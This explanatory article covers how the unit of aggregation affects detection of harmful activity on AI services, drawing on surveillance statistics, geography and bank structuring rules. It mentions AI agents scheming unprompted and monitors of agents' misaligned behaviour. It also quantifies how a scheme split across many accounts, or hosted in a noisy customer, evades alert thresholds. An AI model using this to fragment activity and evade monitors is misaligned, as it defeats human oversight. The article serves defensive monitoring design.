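# Signal dilution and fragmentation: choosing the level at which to monitor for harmful activity

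## What a monitor counts, and over which group

Signal dilution and signal fragmentation are two ways a monitoring system can miss harmful activity even though its records contain traces of it. Both result from the choice of a unit of aggregation, the group over which the monitor adds up evidence before deciding whether to raise an alert. A bank can add up odd payments by card or by branch. A company that serves an AI model can count worrying requests by conversation, by account, or across all its users. Dilution happens when the group is so large that normal variation in everyone else's activity hides the harmful activity. Fragmentation happens when the harmful activity is spread across many small groups, so that each contains too little of it to look unusual.

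Here, a scheme means a set of actions that serve one harmful aim, whoever carries them out. It could involve one person with twenty accounts, several people with a shared plan, or AI agents acting without anyone's instruction. Its footprint is the accounts, time span and kinds of activity over which it is spread. Choosing a unit to monitor would be easy if the footprint were known in advance, but it almost never is.

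### Flagged events, and why most of them are benign

Monitoring of an AI service usually starts with a classifier, a model that scores how likely each message or action is to be harmful. Anything that scores above a cut-off becomes a flagged event. A flag at this first stage means only that the message or action is mildly suspicious.

Monitoring is difficult partly because harmful and legitimate work look alike. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own network, asks for much the same help as a real intruder. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for the company's model GPT-6 Astra, says they may flag legitimate activity, including work with no direct link to cybersecurity and tasks in which an agent runs for a long time.

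*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifiers that block attempts to trick a model out of its safety rules, cites a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic for an earlier system of the same kind, or 3,800 refusals per million requests. Suppose that ten of the million requests belonged to a scheme and the classifier caught them all. Then 3,790 of the 3,800 refused requests, or 99.7%, would still be benign. A classifier that only feeds a counter will flag more requests than one that refuses them outright, because it can use a lower cut-off when a wrong flag doesn't affect the user.

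The benign base rate is the number of flagged events that ordinary use produces per unit and per period. No provider can have a person read all of them, but it can raise the threshold so that only events that look bad on their own reach a reviewer. IT Brief UK reported OpenAI's figures for a monitor of its own coding agents. Over five months and tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level. People can read a thousand cases. But a high threshold misses a scheme whose every piece looks minor. To catch one, the provider has to add weak flags together, so it must decide which group to add them over.

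### From single steps to whole fleets

The smallest unit is the step, which is one message or one action by an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, running commands and calling other software). OpenAI monitors at this level, among others, with Astra. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stop the activity when they find it.

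A session is one conversation, or one agent's run at a task from start to finish. Some harm is visible only across a whole session. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the same model, describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal the user's intent but typically no single message does. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI has a monitor read everything that its staff's coding agents saw and did, and the more severe cases reach a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

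An account includes all the sessions under one login or access key. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says that a classifier's detection can immediately change a single response, and that a pattern of violations can lead to action against the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag either a conversation or an account.

The organisation is the level above the account: the customer that signs the contract and pays the bill. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, scores abuse by customer. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, the classifier's results feed a score that reflects how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, and whether repeated attempts suggest intent. Once a review has confirmed enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually gives it a chance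 to explain. Microsoft's *Risks safety monitor* describes a companion tool that gives each end user an abuse score. The tool works only if the customer sends a user identifier with its requests, so the units a monitor can use depend partly on what others choose to record.

A fleet of agents, meaning a set of agent instances that run side by side, does not fit neatly on the ladder because one fleet may run under a single account or many. Monitors can also count flags at this level. In a simulation over more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A total like that describes how a model tends to behave across all its runs but does not identify the run that went wrong.

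### Chance, false alarms and power

Ordinary use does not produce the same number of flags every week. An account that averages 4 may produce 2 in one week and 7 in the next with nothing amiss, and a monitor has to know how much of this to expect. The usual starting model for counts of separate, fairly rare events is the Poisson distribution. If the average count is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

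P(X = k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

For an account with λ = 4, this gives a probability of about 20% for exactly 4 events, 6% for exactly 7, and 0.5% for exactly 10.

The standard deviation measures how far a count typically falls from its average (it is the square root of the average squared gap between the two). For a Poisson count it is √λ, so 2 for this account. The sum of independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, and its average is the sum of their averages. A hundred such accounts therefore average 400 flagged events a week together, with a standard deviation of √400 = 20. This is only ten times the standard deviation for one account, even though there are a hundred times as many accounts, because they do not all have their busy weeks at once and much of the variation cancels.

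The alert threshold is the count at which the monitor sends a unit for review. A false alarm occurs when benign activity alone reaches that count. Power is the probability that the alert fires when a scheme is present. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but reduces power, so any level of monitoring can look good if judged on only one of the two. A fair comparison between levels has to hold the false alarm rate fixed and compare power.

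The Poisson model makes the monitor look somewhat better than it is, because it assumes that events arrive independently and at a steady average rate. In practice, one long conversation can set off several flags in a row, a security firm's accounts produce flags all day, and a news story can send thousands of users to the same sensitive subject in one afternoon. Unless the monitor allows for these effects, real counts spread more widely than √λ, and a threshold set from the formula gives more false alarms than predicted.

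### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers call this dependence on units the modifiable areal unit problem. The results of an analysis change with the areas over which the analyst adds up the data. Tuson, Yap and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating geography into a new generalized theoretical and statistical framework*, trace the problem's first identification to 1934 and its name to 1979. Results can change with the size of the areas, as when an analyst moves from counties to states (the scale effect), or with where the boundaries run when the number of areas stays the same (the zoning effect). *S-maup*, a paper that proposes a statistical test for the problem, points out that the actual map of the United States is only one of many ways to group its counties into 50 units.

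Tuson and colleagues measured the zoning effect in Perth, London and the US state of Georgia. They made 100 maps of each place by joining the smallest available census areas with their neighbours into larger districts of a fixed target population. Only the district boundaries differed between maps of the same place. On each map, they marked the districts that stood out statistically for high rates of emergency mental health visits in Perth, high crime in London and low income in Georgia. If a small area was in a marked district on one map, it was also in one on another map just 65% of the time in Perth and London, and 74% in Georgia.

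The level at which data are combined can change where an epidemic appears to have begun. In *Spatial aggregation choice in the era of digital and administrative surveillance*, Lee, Arab and colleagues (2022) used medical claims to look for the sources of seven US flu seasons between 2002 and 2009, once by county and once by state. They took the tenth of locations where the season started earliest as possible sources, and rated a source as more probable the more closely the starting week elsewhere tracked the distance from it. In four of the seven seasons, none of the 50 most probable source counties lay inside either of the two most probable source states. Where the results did overlap, the overlap was small. In 2006–2007, the matching counties held 7% of Alabama's population and 6% of Georgia's. The state data also showed the season starting late, after counties with 62% of the state's population,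 on average, had already started theirs.

Tuson and colleagues recommend working at the smallest meaningful unit, but their main concern is to estimate how two variables, such as poverty and crime, are related, and large units bias that estimate. They acknowledge that small units generally have more variance, and variance is a large part of the problem when a monitor is looking for a handful of extra events. Lee and colleagues also note that, in disease data, noise at fine scales may mask the signal.

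Both effects also apply to accounts. Moving from accounts to organisations changes the scale. Grouping the same accounts by country or payment card instead of by contract, with the same number of groups, changes the zoning.

### A platform with 10,000 accounts

An example platform serves 100 organisations with 100 accounts each. Each account's weekly count of benign flagged events follows the Poisson model with a mean of 4, independently of the other accounts. The provider can add up the week's events by account, by organisation or over the whole platform. The account totals don't separate events by step or session.

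The provider sets one threshold for each level so that all the units at that level together raise a false alarm in about one week in twenty. The thresholds below are the lowest whole numbers that stay within that limit. An alert fires when a count reaches or exceeds the threshold.

| Level | Units | Average benign events per unit | Standard deviation | Alert threshold | Chance of any false alarm in a week |
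| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | 1 | 40,000 | 200 | 40,330 | 5.0% |
| Organisation | 100 | 400 | 20 | 468 | 4.8% |
| Account | 10,000 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4.8% |

The percentages in two rows are slightly below 5 because events are counted in whole numbers. Lowering the account threshold from 16 to 15 would raise the weekly chance of a false alarm somewhere on the platform to 18%.

The platform's alert threshold is 1.65 standard deviations above its average, an organisation's is 3.4 and an account's is 6. The thresholds rise because each additional unit monitored is another chance for a false alarm, so any one organisation can be allowed to trigger a false alert only about once in 2,000 weeks, and any one account only about once in 200,000.

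A scheme then starts inside one of the organisations. Over the same seven days that the monitor counts, it adds exactly 60 flagged events to the benign ones, three in each of 20 of that organisation's 100 accounts. The other 80 accounts and the other 99 organisations carry on as before. The provider does not know which organisation or accounts are involved, or how many accounts there are in the scheme.

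## How large groups hide a small scheme

The scheme's 60 flagged events add 15% to its organisation's average weekly count and 0.15% to the platform's. Detection depends more on how 60 compares with the normal week-to-week variation in the monitored total than on these percentages.

### The square-root law

Signal strength is the excess that a scheme adds to a group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's benign count. Take a group of m accounts, each averaging λ benign events a week, and suppose that the whole scheme, with its E extra events, lies inside the group. The benign total averages mλ. If the accounts are independent, that total is a Poisson count with a standard deviation of √(mλ), and the signal strength is

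S = E / √(mλ)

Adding accounts that have no part in the scheme raises m but doesn't change E. Signal strength is then inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a group 100 times as large has a tenth of the signal strength. In the example, S is 60/20 = 3.0 for the organisation and 60/200 = 0.3 for the platform.

The chance of detecting the scheme also depends on the alert thresholds. An organisation's alert goes off at 468 events. The scheme supplies 60 of these, so the alert goes off when there are at least 408 benign events, which happens in about 35% of weeks. The platform's alert goes off when there are at least 40,270 benign events in addition to the scheme's 60, which happens in about 9% of weeks. Without the scheme, the platform's alert would still go off in 5% of weeks, so more than half of the alerts it raised during such a scheme would have gone off without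 it.

Even the 9% is partly due to the platform's threshold being only 1.65 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.4 for an organisation. To have an 80% chance of triggering an alert, a scheme would need to add about 85 events if the provider monitors organisations and about 500 if it monitors only the platform total. If both thresholds were the same number of standard deviations above average, the scheme would need ten times as many events at the platform level, instead of six.

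The law holds only when the extra accounts contain no part of the scheme. Reis and Mandl (2003), in *Integrating syndromic surveillance data across multiple locations*, added simulated outbreaks to the visit records of two hospitals. Separate models for each hospital were better at detecting outbreaks confined to one of them, while a model of the pooled data was better at detecting outbreaks spread evenly across both.

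The number of accounts also matters only through the benign events they produce. Suppose the scheme's host were a security firm whose 100 accounts together average 1,600 flagged events a week instead of 400. The standard deviation would be 40 and the signal strength 1.5. At the same false alarm rate, power would drop from 35% to about 3%, with no change in the number of accounts. A schemer who can choose where to work could therefore lower the chance of detection by choosing a customer with more flagged benign activity.

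Burkom, Loschen and colleagues (2008), in *Tradeoffs Driving Policy and Research Decisions in Biosurveillance*, describe the same effect in data from ESSENCE, a disease-surveillance system that US military and civilian agencies use. About six of the 32 clinics saw the great majority of the patients with respiratory illness. An outbreak near those clinics needed many cases to become statistically significant, while a much smaller one would stand out near clinics with few visits.

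Their experiments also allow a rough check of the square-root law. They added the same 100 simulated outbreaks to daily visit counts at three levels and used detection methods that first remove seasonal and weekday patterns. They then varied the outbreaks' size to find how many cases were needed for a 75% chance of an alert by the third day.

| Daily count watched | Median visits per day | Outbreak cases needed |
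| --- | --- | --- |
| Small clinic | 3 | 23 |
| Large clinic | 166 | 170 |
| Whole state | 829 | 660 |

The large clinic has 55 times as many visits as the small one, and an outbreak there has to be 7.4 times as large to be detected, which matches the square root of 55. The match is partly luck, since the ratio is 8.2 for a 90% chance of detection. The state has five times as many visits as the large clinic, so by the square-root law, the outbreak should have to be 2.2 times as large. It actually has to be 3.9 times as large, nearly keeping pace with the visits, because something at the state level makes the background noisier than a sum of independent parts would be.

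### When accounts rise and fall together

The likely cause is that the parts are not independent. The square-root law assumes that busy and quiet accounts cancel out, but they can't when something moves many of them in the same direction at once. A news story, a public holiday, a new model release, or a change to the classifier that produces the flags can have this effect.

Let each account's count have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and let any two accounts have correlation c, which is 0 for independent counts and 1 for counts that move in perfect step. The covariance of each pair, meaning what the pair's shared movement adds to the variance of a sum, is then cσ². The variance of the group total is the sum of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, because each account pairs with m − 1 others:

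Var(total) = mσ² + m(m − 1)cσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)c]

The term in square brackets is the penalty for correlation. When c = 0.01, a correlation too weak to notice by comparing any two accounts, the penalty is 1.99 for an organisation of 100 accounts and about 101 for the platform.

| Group tested | Accounts | Standard deviation, independent | Signal strength | Standard deviation, c = 0.01 | Signal strength |
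| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One organisation | 100 | 20 | 3.0 | 28 | 2.1 |
| Ten organisations | 1,000 | 63 | 0.95 | 210 | 0.29 |
| Platform | 10,000 | 200 | 0.3 | 2,010 | 0.03 |

A modest shared fluctuation is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. If accounts average 4 events each, and their expected counts all rise and fall by the same percentage with a standard deviation of 5%, the correlation between accounts is almost exactly 0.01. For a group with an expected total of 40,000 events, a 5% change is 2,000 events, far more than the 60 the scheme adds.

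Once m is much larger than 1/c (100 accounts here), the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to m instead of to its square root, so doubling the group roughly halves the signal strength. This fits the jump between the large clinic and the state in the figures from Burkom and colleagues, although other differences between those series could also contribute.

A provider that set its thresholds assuming independence would first notice the false alarms. If the totals are roughly bell-shaped, the platform monitor would go off in about 43% of ordinary weeks instead of 5%. The organisation monitors would together produce about 0.8 false alarms a week instead of the planned one every twenty weeks. Raising the thresholds to restore the intended rates would cut the organisation monitor's power from 35% to about 12%, and the platform monitor's to just over 5%, barely above its false alarm rate.

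Real counts show this extra variation. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) used four daily series from hospital emergency departments around Seattle, averaging 2, 10, 35 and 60 visits a day. In a Poisson series the variance equals the mean, but in these series it was 1.3, 1.6, 2.8 and 4.3 times the mean, respectively. A shared daily swing of 23% to 25% would be enough to produce the ratios for the three larger series. The four series count different illnesses, from pneumonia admissions to all respiratory complaints, so they are not one population at four levels of aggregation. But all four showed seasonal and weekday patterns, which are the kind of shared movement the formula describes.

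Jackson and colleagues then added the same 310 simulated outbreaks, of 5 to 50 cases each, to every series on 183 start dates. They compared six detection methods, each set to raise one alert per 100 days on the data without added outbreaks. The best method caught 85.3% of the outbreaks in the series with 2 visits a day and 27.8% in the series with 60 visits a day. Because the alert rate was the same throughout, a looser threshold on the small series can't explain the difference.

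Signal strength predicts the individual results fairly well. In the series that averaged 35 visits, with a standard deviation of 9.9, the best method caught a one-day surge of 20 cases (2.0 standard deviations) 46% of the time and a surge of 35 cases (3.5 standard deviations) 84% of the time. A simple bell-curve calculation at the same alert rate predicts 38% and 89%.

A monitor can recover some of the loss by estimating a shared swing and subtracting it. The best method in the Seattle study was a regression with terms for weekday, month, holidays and long-term trend. It caught 54% of the outbreaks overall, against 34% to 45% for the other five methods, which made no such correction for the weekday. Large groups have an advantage here because their shared swings are easier to estimate. In the ESSENCE data, the yearly cycle and weekday pattern are clear in the statewide total and fade as the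 area shrinks.

In the example, the provider could scale each organisation's expected count by how busy the other 99 organisations are that week. Together they average 39,600 events a week, enough to measure a shared swing to within about half a per cent, or 2 events in an organisation that averages 400. The organisation's signal strength would return almost to 3.0 if the swing affected every organisation alike. The provider can compare the platform total only with earlier totals, which helps little when a news story sends everyone to the same subject for the first time.

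### Experiments that blurred the map

Disease researchers have tested the effect of large units more directly, by recording the patients' locations in the same outbreaks less and less precisely. The results of two of these studies appear to contradict each other. Both studies used the scan statistic, which compares the number of cases inside each of many overlapping circles on a map with the number expected there.

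For *Effect of spatial resolution on cluster detection* (2007), Ozonoff, Jeffery and colleagues generated 3,000 artificial maps of a circular region. Each map had 90 cases scattered at random and a cluster of 10 more in a small square. The researchers analysed every map with exact locations and then with 12 increasingly coarse grids, moving all the cases in a grid cell to a single point. For a city the size of Boston, the finest grid corresponds roughly to census tracts and the second coarsest to ZIP codes (US postal districts).

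With exact locations, power was nearly 100%. On the coarsest grid it was about 40%. Detections in the wrong place rose from about 2% to nearly 20% or more as soon as the researchers applied any grid at all, and then grew only slowly. (The paper's methods section also counts maps with no significant cluster as false detections. On that definition, the rate would have had to reach about 60% on the coarsest grid, which doesn't fit a slow rise.)

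Jones and Kulldorff (2012), in *Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection*, used 122,500 real episodes of viral lung infection in and around Tennessee to build 10,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each. They planted one cluster in each data set, varying its place, size and intensity, then analysed every data set by home address, by ZIP code and by county. Compared with home addresses, the power to detect the cluster fell by an average of only 1.4% with ZIP codes and 2.0% with counties.

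The studies disagree partly because they define "power" differently. Jones and Kulldorff counted a success whenever the software found a significant cluster anywhere on the map. Ozonoff and colleagues also required the centre of the reported cluster to lie within one cluster radius of the true centre. Blurring the data makes this requirement hard to meet because it moves the cases to the grid points. An alert caused by the right cases can still fail if the nearest grid point is too far from the true centre.

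The definition can't fully explain the difference, because Jones and Kulldorff also scored their results by the stricter rule, and the average loss was still only 1.8% for ZIP codes and 7.1% for counties. The size of the planted clusters explains much of the remaining difference. On the artificial maps, even the widest cluster could fit inside one cell of the coarsest grid, where its cases mixed with unrelated ones. In Tennessee, the clusters had radii between 1.6 and 48 kilometres. An average county there has the area of a circle with a radius of about 15 kilometres, so most of the clusters were larger than an average county.

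The clusters also differed in intensity. Every artificial map had a tenth of its cases in one small square, at more than ten times the normal risk, so the software found nearly all the clusters when it had exact locations, and less precise locations could only lower the detection rate. The risk inside the Tennessee clusters ranged from normal to ten times normal, and many were hard to find at any resolution. For clusters with a radius of up to 16 kilometres, power never passed 26% even with home addresses, so there was little power to lose by using coarser locations. Consistent with this, county data performed worst relative to address data when the clusters were large and intense.

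Jones and Kulldorff attribute the conflicting results to the other study's fixed number of cluster cases, high risk level and evenly spread population. They also point out that it searched only in space. Their method searched in time as well, and they had confined each planted cluster to three months. Replacing an address with a county leaves the dates intact, so some of the evidence remained.

Neither experiment combined all its data into a single figure, as a platform total does. Even the coarsest data in Tennessee left 95 counties that the software could compare and join into larger areas. The 2% loss there suggests that a provider could keep organisation totals, discard account totals, and still notice some large schemes. It does not support monitoring only a single figure for the whole platform.

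### What it costs to lose the location

Coarse data also made the reported clusters less accurate in Tennessee. Jones and Kulldorff measured the positive predictive value, the share of cases in the reported clusters that belonged to the planted one. It fell by 25.8% on average with ZIP codes and 37.3% with counties. For small clusters at county level it stayed below 5%, so more than 19 of every 20 cases handed to an investigator would have been unrelated to the outbreak.

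The reported clusters did contain more of the true cases, by about 19% at either level. Both results occur because, with coarse data, the scanning circle has to extend from the central point of one ZIP code or county to that of the next to cover an outbreak that crosses the boundary, and it includes everyone in between. The circles found with ZIP codes and counties had radii about 20% larger than those found with addresses.

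Savory, Cox and colleagues (2010), in *Enhancing spatial detection accuracy for syndromic surveillance with street level incidence data*, came close to isolating how coarse location data affect a monitor's ability to locate an outbreak. They studied the US military's version of ESSENCE, which placed each patient at the centre of a ZIP code, and tried street addresses instead. They added simulated clusters to real data on flu-like illnesses from 36 military clinics and hospitals serving California. The clusters had radii of 2, 5 and 10 miles and were placed at ten locations and on 35 dates. They made the clusters conspicuous on purpose, and 99.87% of the alerts reached the strongest level of statistical significance. The study therefore shows how well a monitor can locate an obvious outbreak, but not whether finer data help it notice a faint one.

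With ZIP codes, the centre of the reported cluster was on average 3.5, 6.5 and 8.4 miles from the true centre for the three cluster sizes, respectively. Street addresses cut these distances to 1.2, 2.3 and 5.8 miles, reductions of 65%, 65% and 31%. With ZIP codes, 78% of alerts for the smallest clusters, 36% for the middle size and 29% for the largest had a radius of zero, because the software had found an excess at one point on the map and none around it. With street addresses, no alerts had a radius of zero.

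The street-level version also used a different statistical model, which could have explained the gain. Savory and colleagues checked by running the new model on ZIP codes, and the location errors were no smaller than before. The improvement came from the street data, even though they could place only 73.5% of patients at a street address and left the rest at the centre of a ZIP code or at the clinic. A provider whose customers send end-user identifiers with only some requests is in a similar position, and these results suggest that a partial record is still worth using.

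In the running example, an alert on the organisation leaves the reviewer with at least 468 flagged events to sort through. The scheme produced 60 of them, or at most 13%. An alert on the platform total leaves at least 40,330, of which at most 0.15% belong to the scheme. Correcting for shared swings can improve the decision to raise an alert, but the reviewer still has to sort through the same events.

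How much this matters depends on what the provider does next. If it first contacts the customer, as Microsoft does with Azure customers, it needs only the organisation's name to begin. To suspend accounts, it must know which 20 of the 100 to suspend. New York City's health department had a similar need during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it searched for clusters by census tract, a district far smaller than a county. *Detecting COVID-19 Clusters at High Spatiotemporal Resolution* (Greene, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the patients in one cluster had attended the same social gathering, and that another cluster led the department to send testing and outreach to the area.

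## How small units split a scheme below the alert level

The account monitor almost never detects the scheme, even though the scheme's excess is proportionally much larger in an account than in the whole organisation. Three extra events are 75% of an account's weekly average of 4, while the full 60 are only 15% of the organisation's average. If the account monitor did raise an alert, the provider would know exactly where to look.

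Suppose that a scheme spreads E extra events evenly over k accounts, each of which averages λ benign events. Each account gains E/k events, so its signal strength is

S = E / (k√λ)

The threshold stays the same because the benign activity in each account has not changed. Doubling the number of accounts in the scheme therefore halves the signal in each one. Dilution has a smaller effect, since doubling a group by adding uninvolved accounts reduces its signal by only 29%.

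In the example, the signal strength per account is 60/(20 × 2) = 1.5, and the threshold is 6 standard deviations above average. An account with three scheme events reaches the threshold of 16 only if it also has at least 13 benign ones, which happens in about 0.027% of weeks. The chance that at least one of the 20 accounts reaches the threshold is 1 − (1 − 0.00027)^20, or about 0.55%. If one account held all 60 scheme events, it would pass the threshold without any benign events.

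| Accounts in the scheme | Scheme events in each | Chance that a given one raises an alert | Chance that at least one does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 15 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 12 | 57% | 98% |
| 6 | 10 | 21% | 77% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.027% | 0.55% |
| 60 | 1 | 0.002% | 0.12% |

Each additional account is another chance for an alert, but each account's chance of triggering one shrinks much faster than the number of accounts grows. The organisation monitor's power is 35% in every row, as long as all the accounts belong to the same organisation.

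The example fixes the number of scheme events at three per account. In practice, a classifier flags some of a scheme's actions and misses others, so the number would vary. If it follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, each account's total is a Poisson count with a mean of 7. Any one account then has about a 0.24% chance of reaching 16, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 5%. That is roughly nine times the earlier figure, because a few accounts collect far more than three scheme events by chance. But the platform's innocent accounts together also have a 5% chance of producing a false alarm in any week, so an alert would be about as likely to come from one of them.

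Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. A threshold of 7 would flag about 11 of the scheme's 20 accounts, along with about 1,100 innocent ones.

A scheme can also grow very large in this way without being noticed. With exactly three events per account, it could reach about 2,500 accounts and 7,600 flagged events before there was an even chance that any of the accounts would trigger an alert. The original 60 events barely changed the platform total, but 7,600 would put it 38 standard deviations above its average.

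### Evidence that can be added up, and evidence that can't

The provider could undo this kind of fragmentation by adding the right accounts back together, because each flagged event is some evidence, though weak. Suppose 20 people each toss the same coin ten times, and each gets six heads. None of them has reason to doubt the coin, since a fair one gives six or more heads 38% of the time. Together they have 120 heads in 200 tosses, and a fair coin gives at least that many only about 0.3% of the time.

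Statisticians can measure the evidence in an observation x by how much more probable it is under a scheme than under ordinary use:

s(x) = ln [P(x | scheme) / P(x | ordinary use)]

A positive score is evidence of a scheme, and a score of zero is no evidence either way. If the observations are independent in both cases, the probabilities multiply and the scores add. In the version of the example where the scheme raises an account's average from 4 to 7, an account with n flagged events has a score of n·ln(7/4) − 3, or about 0.56n − 3. The scores of the scheme's 20 accounts add up to about 0.56N − 60, where N is their total number of flagged events. Because this sum depends only on N, a monitor that knew which 20 accounts to add up would lose nothing by ignoring how the events were distributed among them.

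Other evidence appears only when units are viewed together. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, either of which turns it on or off. Someone who records only the bottom switch finds it up half the time, whether the light is on or off, and the same is true of the top switch. Each switch's position therefore scores zero, and the scores add up to zero, even though anyone who sees both switches can tell whether the light is on.

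Some schemes consist of requests that ordinary users make all the time, and only the whole set serves a harmful aim. A classifier that reads one request at a time has no basis for flagging any of them. The scheme would then produce zero flagged events instead of 60, and adding up its flags across any group would still give zero. OpenAI's test conversations about self-harm and violence are a milder case within one session, since typically no single message reveals the intent.

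Counts per account are enough for evidence that adds up, and they are easy to keep. For evidence that appears only when requests are combined, the provider has to keep at least a summary of what the requests were about, and a monitor has to consider the requests together (later sections describe tests of AI monitors that do this). Both kinds of evidence require a wider unit, but adding up scores across it is enough only for the first kind.

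### Adding up cash

US banks have dealt with split transactions for decades. The federal regulation *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* (eCFR) requires a bank to report each deposit, withdrawal or other payment of more than $10,000 in cash. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that makes them available to law enforcement. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Treasury introduced the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. In 1987, the Treasury began requiring banks to add transactions together because customers were splitting them to avoid a report.

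The current version of that rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and if they bring in, or take out, more than $10,000 in one business day.

| | What the bank adds together | What stays separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | All of its domestic branches | Other banks |
| Time | One business day, including deposits from the night, weekend or holiday before it | Other business days |
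| Person | Transactions by or for the same person | People the bank does not know to be connected |
| Direction | All cash in, or all cash out | Cash in from cash out |

The rule counts transactions by person rather than by account. In one ruling, FinCEN applied it to a customer who had paid cash into several accounts, including $9,000 into the account for its wholesale food business. In another, FinCEN considered a customer who went to two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. The legal test is what the institution knows, and the company knew of both transactions, although neither agent knew of the other's.

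The banks GAO interviewed differed on when to identify the person who hands over the cash, who may not be a customer. Some did so for every transaction, others from about $500, and three large banks did not do so below $10,000. A bank with that last policy can still add up the deposits each customer receives, but it may not notice that the same person made several of them.

The bank also has to decide who counts as one person. FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, says that separately incorporated businesses count as separate persons by default, even if they have the same owner. The bank should treat them as one person once it determines that they do not operate independently, for example because they share staff and an address or one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. An AI provider faces much the same decision about accounts, usually with less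 information about who is behind them.

The same $10,000 threshold can be applied to a different unit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required businesses outside finance to add up cash instalments for a single transaction or for related ones, rather than by day. A buyer who paid over several weeks would come under that rule, while a bank that looked only at daily totals might have nothing to report.

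### An offence without a fixed unit

The daily total leaves a large gap, so in 1986 the US Congress made structuring a separate offence. Govinfo's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars anyone from structuring a transaction with one or more financial institutions to evade the reports. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the person breaks another US law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

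FFIEC's *Appendix G* quotes the definition of structuring, which has none of the limits in the table. Structuring can involve one or more people, any amount of cash, one or more institutions and one or more days. The transactions form a single scheme because of their purpose.

This matches how a scheme is carried out much better than a daily total does, but a bank cannot infer a customer's purpose from a total alone. FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. Neither day's total triggers a report, and examiners tell banks not to assume that structuring has occurred. The bank may need to look at the nature of the transactions and the history of the account. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, likewise states that transactions near the threshold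 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report, the separate form for suspected crime. The bank must file one only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect an attempt to evade the rules.

Cash therefore involves both kinds of evidence. The dollars add up, and a computer can total them. The purpose is visible, if at all, in how the transactions relate to one another and to the customer's normal business. The two parts of the system also cost very different amounts to run. A bulletin from the former OTS, which regulated savings institutions, told them that the definition of structuring did not oblige them to build separate systems to track cash over several days. (The bulletin is no longer in force.)

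Regulators can also lower the threshold without changing the unit they monitor. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses Along the Southwest Border* (2026) describes an order covering businesses such as cheque cashers and money transmitters in parts of Texas and New Mexico. From 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, they must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Anyone who wants to stay below that limit has to split a sum into about ten times as many pieces as before. People can still do this, and FinCEN also encourages the businesses to report transactions that appear to be split to avoid the $1,000 limit.

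National policy may move the other way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the department is considering higher reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The argument for an increase is that it would reduce the number of reports. Adjusted for inflation, the 1972 threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculated that this adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. It would also have let someone splitting a sum to avoid a report make each piece about seven times as large.

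### How well the cash rules work

Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 suspected structuring activities in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, according to GAO, so they evidently notice a good deal of splitting. But the figure doesn't give a detection rate, because the reports are unproven suspicions and nobody can count the split transactions that no institution noticed.

The effect on investigations is no clearer. In GAO's survey of law enforcement agencies, an estimated 91% considered the currency reports important to investigations or prosecutions, but only an estimated 13% tracked how they used them. The criminal investigation branch of the US tax authority counted about 35 cases a year that began with a currency report between 2020 and 2022. Institutions filed more than 167 million reports between 2014 and 2023. Agencies opened fewer than 3% of them in 2023, the only year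 for which GAO could combine data from the main systems. None of these figures isolates the effect of adding transactions together, since many of the reports concern a single large payment.

Requiring banks to combine transactions is meant to prevent fragmentation, but it can also cause dilution. GAO found signs that banks sometimes combine too many transactions in one report. One large bank had come across reports that named more than 750 parties. Officials from two federal bodies said that large combined reports may group unrelated transactions, which makes it hard to follow the money.

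Agencies opened 52% of the reports with more than 50 parties in 2023 and only 2.3% of those with one to five, which appears to contradict those officials. GAO attributed this to investigators searching the reports by name, since a report with hundreds of names matches more searches whether or not it is useful. Some officials also said that these large reports are likely to produce false matches. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the rules on aggregation, and FinCEN agreed.

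### What splitting costs

Splitting also creates a risk for the person who does it. Officials from most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the cash reports and change their behaviour to avoid them. Many added that this forces criminals to act in ways that are more likely to be detected by other means, such as a bank's report of suspected structuring. GAO did not test these opinions, which come from people who use the reports, but the number of suspected cases shows that avoiding one report often leads to another.

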